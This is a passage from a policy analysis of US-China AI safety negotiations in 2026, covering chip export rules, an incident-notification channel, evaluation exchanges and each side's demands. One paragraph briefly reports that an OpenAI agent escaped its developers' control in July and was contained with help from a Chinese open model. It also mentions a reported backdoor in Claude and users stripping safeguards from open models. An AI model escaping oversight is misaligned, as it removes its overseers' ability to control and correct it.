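McGuire's limits would be much stronger evidence if China accepted them and inspectors could verify compliance. But he gives China little reason to accept the limits, because he would combine them with an effort to keep China further behind. Xin Qiang's complaint about locking in technological advantages accurately describes this plan. Trump might not want the plan either, since in September he rejected a slowdown.

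### Tighter or looser chip controls

Americans who favour talks with China disagree about how strictly to control chips in the meantime. Anthropic argued for tighter controls in a May 2026 policy memo. It reasoned that if Chinese models catch up, companies in both countries will spend less time on safety before a release, and both governments will be more reluctant to regulate. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would gain commercially from the policy. Its argument is also incomplete, because a large lead over China wouldn't stop American companies from racing one another.

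Bessent agreed that the lead mattered, saying that month that he would expect the talks to be different if China had a lead like the American one, Domino Theory reports. He didn't say what part export controls should play.

Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, thought Anthropic's approach would make technical talks harder by presenting Chinese progress as the result of loopholes and theft. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations called export controls "an act of aggression" and suggested that Washington consider loosening them in exchange for a safety pact, since the controls hadn't stopped China from building powerful AI.

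MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep chips out of the safety talks. McGuire agrees, though he wants tighter controls, and he doesn't think they would rule out cooperation on safety.

American export policy on AI chips loosened and then tightened during 2026. In January the Commerce Department began reviewing licence applications for some high-end AI chips case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The administration then approved limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. On 31 May, about two weeks after Trump's visit to Beijing, the department stated that Chinese-owned companies outside China also needed licences. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) notes that the department presented this as a clarification of a 2023 requirement.

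The largest change came on 16 November, just before the Shenzhen meeting, when the department issued a rule on data centres abroad. Chinese companies had been using these data centres to access American chips that they couldn't import. Under the rule, exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide significant computing power to a company headquartered in China. Most exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, because officials consider smuggling through those countries especially likely.

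The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says the restrictions are meant to undermine the ability of such companies to train advanced models on American chips. Officials justified this by the danger that the models would help develop weapons and support cyberattacks. They exempted systems that recommend products or posts to users, which they didn't consider a comparable threat.

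The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Trump met Xi in Shenzhen the same day. A Chinese official could easily have taken the timing as a deliberate insult or a bargaining move. *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says that Trump often takes punitive action on technology before such meetings. But it also gives a domestic explanation, that the Commerce Department was under pressure after reports that it had ignored the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China.

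The department made a point of announcing that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent had led the American side of the AI dialogue in September. MacCarthy and Schonander want to separate safety from export controls, but by November the Treasury was handling both. Chinese negotiators could hardly be expected to treat the two subjects as unrelated.

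Chip controls are a poor test of whether Washington means what it says about restraint. A government might refuse to sell chips to a rival because it sincerely feared military AI, and an insincere one might sell them for the money. Loosening the controls would be clearer evidence that Washington was willing to make concessions for Chinese cooperation.

There is a precedent for such a trade. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea in 2025, Washington suspended for one year a rule that extended export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms, and in exchange Beijing suspended its new controls on rare earths, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. This weakens the American claim that national security controls aren't for bargaining. But each government could see whether the other had suspended its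 restrictions. If Washington traded chips for a promise about AI safety, China would receive the chips at once, and the Americans might not know for years whether China had kept its promise.

### Smaller steps

Experts in both countries have proposed measures that need less trust. The most popular is incident notification, in which one government warns the other when an AI system fails in a way that might look like an attack. A faulty early-warning system or a runaway hacking program could start a crisis, and officials might have only minutes to decide whether the incident was deliberate. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to create a channel for such incidents.

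A dishonest government could use the channel to describe a real attack as a malfunction, but the message would leave a record. If investigators later found evidence of an attack, the false message would damage that government's credibility. Regular use of the channel could therefore slowly become useful evidence of a government's credibility.

Xiao Qian of CISS has also suggested joint or parallel exercises. In a parallel exercise, each government could work through the same hypothetical AI accident with its own staff, and the two could then compare results without having to show each other their real systems. They might find that Chinese and American officials would call different offices, or that each side expected the other to call first.

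Evaluation exchanges also have support on both sides. Some American experts want the two countries to compare how they test models for dangerous abilities and how they control what AI agents may do, without exchanging the models themselves. Cai's list is similar and includes red-teaming and deepfake detection. Such exchanges are useful for safety, but a government could share an excellent test and still ignore the results at home.

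Agreeing on terms is the easiest step, and the Track II teams have already defined many of them in their glossaries. Xiao wants talks on terminology and risk frameworks to continue.

Sun has the most ambitious proposal on nuclear weapons. He thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, so he would divide the use of these weapons into stages of deployment and decision-making, identify the dangers at each stage, and negotiate red lines. This would extend the Lima agreement beyond the final decision. He also wants Washington and Beijing to persuade Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle of human control. Britain and France did so in 2022, but Russia has not and objects to the phrase itself.

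### Xiao Qian's case for cooperation despite distrust

Xiao made the fullest argument for these steps in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, published in *Foreign Policy* in September 2026. She accepts that the two countries will go on competing despite any talks, but wants them to manage particular dangers that neither can keep outside its borders. R. David Edelman, who appeared with her at a UN conference that summer, similarly described their Track II dialogue as resting on mutual interest, not trust.

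She cites signs that official views are converging. Trump issued an executive order and a memorandum on AI security in June, and Xi devoted one of the four parts of his Shanghai speech to safety. She also lists setbacks from the same months. Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies amid accusations that they had copied the abilities of American models, and Beijing accused Washington of double standards. China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then stopped its staff from using Claude.

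Xiao criticises both governments. She writes that Washington wants to discuss shared risks while treating China's most advanced AI as a strategic threat. She adds that Beijing asks for substantive technical talks but hasn't published an agenda or goals for them, which lets the Americans shape much of the discussion. Her emphasis had changed since May, when she asked only Washington for "a shift in mindset" in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (Xiao, 2026).

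She divides the possible work into three areas, using categories from the International AI Safety Report, a survey by more than 100 experts:

- Against misuse by criminals and terrorists, the governments could agree on types of critical infrastructure to protect and draw up voluntary lists of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities.
- On malfunctions, they could set up a regular technical working group to compare testing methods, incident reports and release practices.
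- On wider social effects, they could start with child protection, jobs and education, where she expects the least political resistance.

Her conditions for success are modest. She asks governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue, and she says researchers need places to meet, online or in other countries, where they can disagree without fear of losing a visa or getting their employers into trouble.

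She also sees an "expertise-authority gap" that would affect the incident channel, because companies and universities know most about advanced AI while governments have the authority to act in a crisis. A hotline would be of little use if nobody at either end understood the problem. She would begin with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies and let a larger system develop from there.

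Xiao cites the OpenAI agent's escape in July as an example of why cooperation matters. An open Chinese model from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) helped contain the agent. This shows that Chinese technology can be useful in an American emergency, but it is weaker evidence for cooperation between governments, because anyone could download the model without asking Beijing.

Her argument is strong on accidents, but she says much less about weapons. In the September article, she doesn't propose that either country disclose how it controls military AI or that officers join the talks. The steps she recommends could make an accidental war less likely, but each government's pledges about its own forces would remain as hard to check as before.

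The proposal on critical infrastructure is a partial exception. American officials accuse China of planting malware in American power, water and transport systems, as the China-US Focus commentary mentions. If both governments agreed to leave such systems alone, the voluntary list would restrict something that at least one of them may be doing, and investigators might be able to detect some violations.

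### The demands compared

| Demand, and who makes it | Can outsiders observe it? | What does it cost the giver? | Could an insincere state meet it? | Has either side moved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relief from chip controls (Chinese officials) | Mostly, since Washington publishes its rules | A lot, if the chips speed up Chinese military AI | Yes, for the sales | Washington loosened in January 2026 and tightened in November |
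| No new restrictions just before talks (Xiao) | Yes | A short delay | Yes | No, as the November rule showed |
| An equal part in writing rules (Chinese officials, Cai) | Partly, because drafting is private | Control over the wording | Yes, by sharing a weak text | A little, in the nearly matching texts of September 2026 |
| A UN setting (Chinese officials) | Yes | Influence for Washington, little for Beijing | Yes, by attending and agreeing to nothing | Washington moved away in 2025; Beijing founded WAICO outside the UN |
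| No rules meant to preserve a lead (Chinese officials and scholars) | No, because it depends on motive | Possibly the lead itself | Yes, with neutral wording | No |
| Commitments that outlast a president (Chinese experts) | Yes, if Congress passes a law | Freedom to change course | Less easily | A Senate committee drafted one on human judgment |
| Human control over nuclear use (American officials) | The words, but not the systems | Very little | Yes | China agreed in November 2024 |
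| Published military policy (American officials) | Yes, but not whether commanders follow it | Some secrecy | Yes | China promised transparency in February 2026 |
| Officers and technical experts in the talks (American experts) | Yes, if governments name their delegates | Little | Yes | China sent technical ministries to Geneva, but neither side listed defence officials |
| Verification (mostly experts) | Yes, inspectors would know if they got access | Commercial and military secrets | Only by hiding things from inspectors | No |
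| Limits on China's development (McGuire) | Only with inspections | A lot for China, less for the United States | Yes, if inspections are weak | No |
| Incident notification (experts on both sides) | Partly, when incidents later become public | Embarrassment and some secrets | Yes, by reporting selectively | Both agreed to a channel in September 2026 |

An insincere government could meet most of these demands, so meeting one wouldn't prove much. Refusing an easy one may be more informative. Washington didn't delay its chip rule by a few weeks, and Beijing hasn't published a general account of how its forces test AI, which it could do without revealing a weapon's design. There are other possible explanations, such as the scandal over smuggled chips and the Chinese army's general habit of secrecy. Still, both cases suggest that neither government will accept even a small inconvenience to gain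 the other's trust.

### When good faith looks like surrender

Larger concessions would be better evidence that a pledge is credible, but politicians and officials find them hardest to defend at home. Chinese officials would welcome relief from chip controls as a sign that Washington isn't trying to hold their country back. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the best American chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". A president who relaxed the controls to encourage a Chinese promise would have to answer critics like Moolenaar, and would have nothing to show them until China kept the promise.

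Access to the strongest American models causes the same problem. Anthropic let about 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, use Mythos to find and repair weaknesses in their software, and Amodei refused a request from a Chinese think tank. Someone in Beijing could reasonably ask why Americans who call cyberattacks a shared danger won't let Chinese organisations use the same defensive tool. Triolo called giving China access "politically radioactive" in Washington, where a tool that helps defenders find weaknesses also looks like a weapon.

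Americans who ask for deep inspections want to know whether a Chinese company has kept its word. But those inspections could give the company's weights and training data to the government of its foreign competitors. Washington would probably react no better if Chinese inspectors asked to examine an unreleased American model.

Open models raise a similar conflict. Users can remove the safeguards from a model they download, so an American worried about terrorists might ask China to stop releasing its most powerful models. MacCarthy and Schonander expect Beijing to see this as a way to cripple its AI industry, which depends heavily on open releases. The request would also be awkward because the Trump administration encourages American companies to release open models.

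Even a successful bilateral agreement could look like a Chinese concession. Americans might take it as proof that Beijing was serious, but some Chinese analysts worry that a "G2", in which two powers decide for everyone else, would damage China's claim to speak for developing countries. Sun insists that cooperation with Washington isn't meant to create a G2. He would take the nuclear principle to the UN. That could protect China's standing there, but it would require Washington to return to a forum where it has been voting against rules on military AI.
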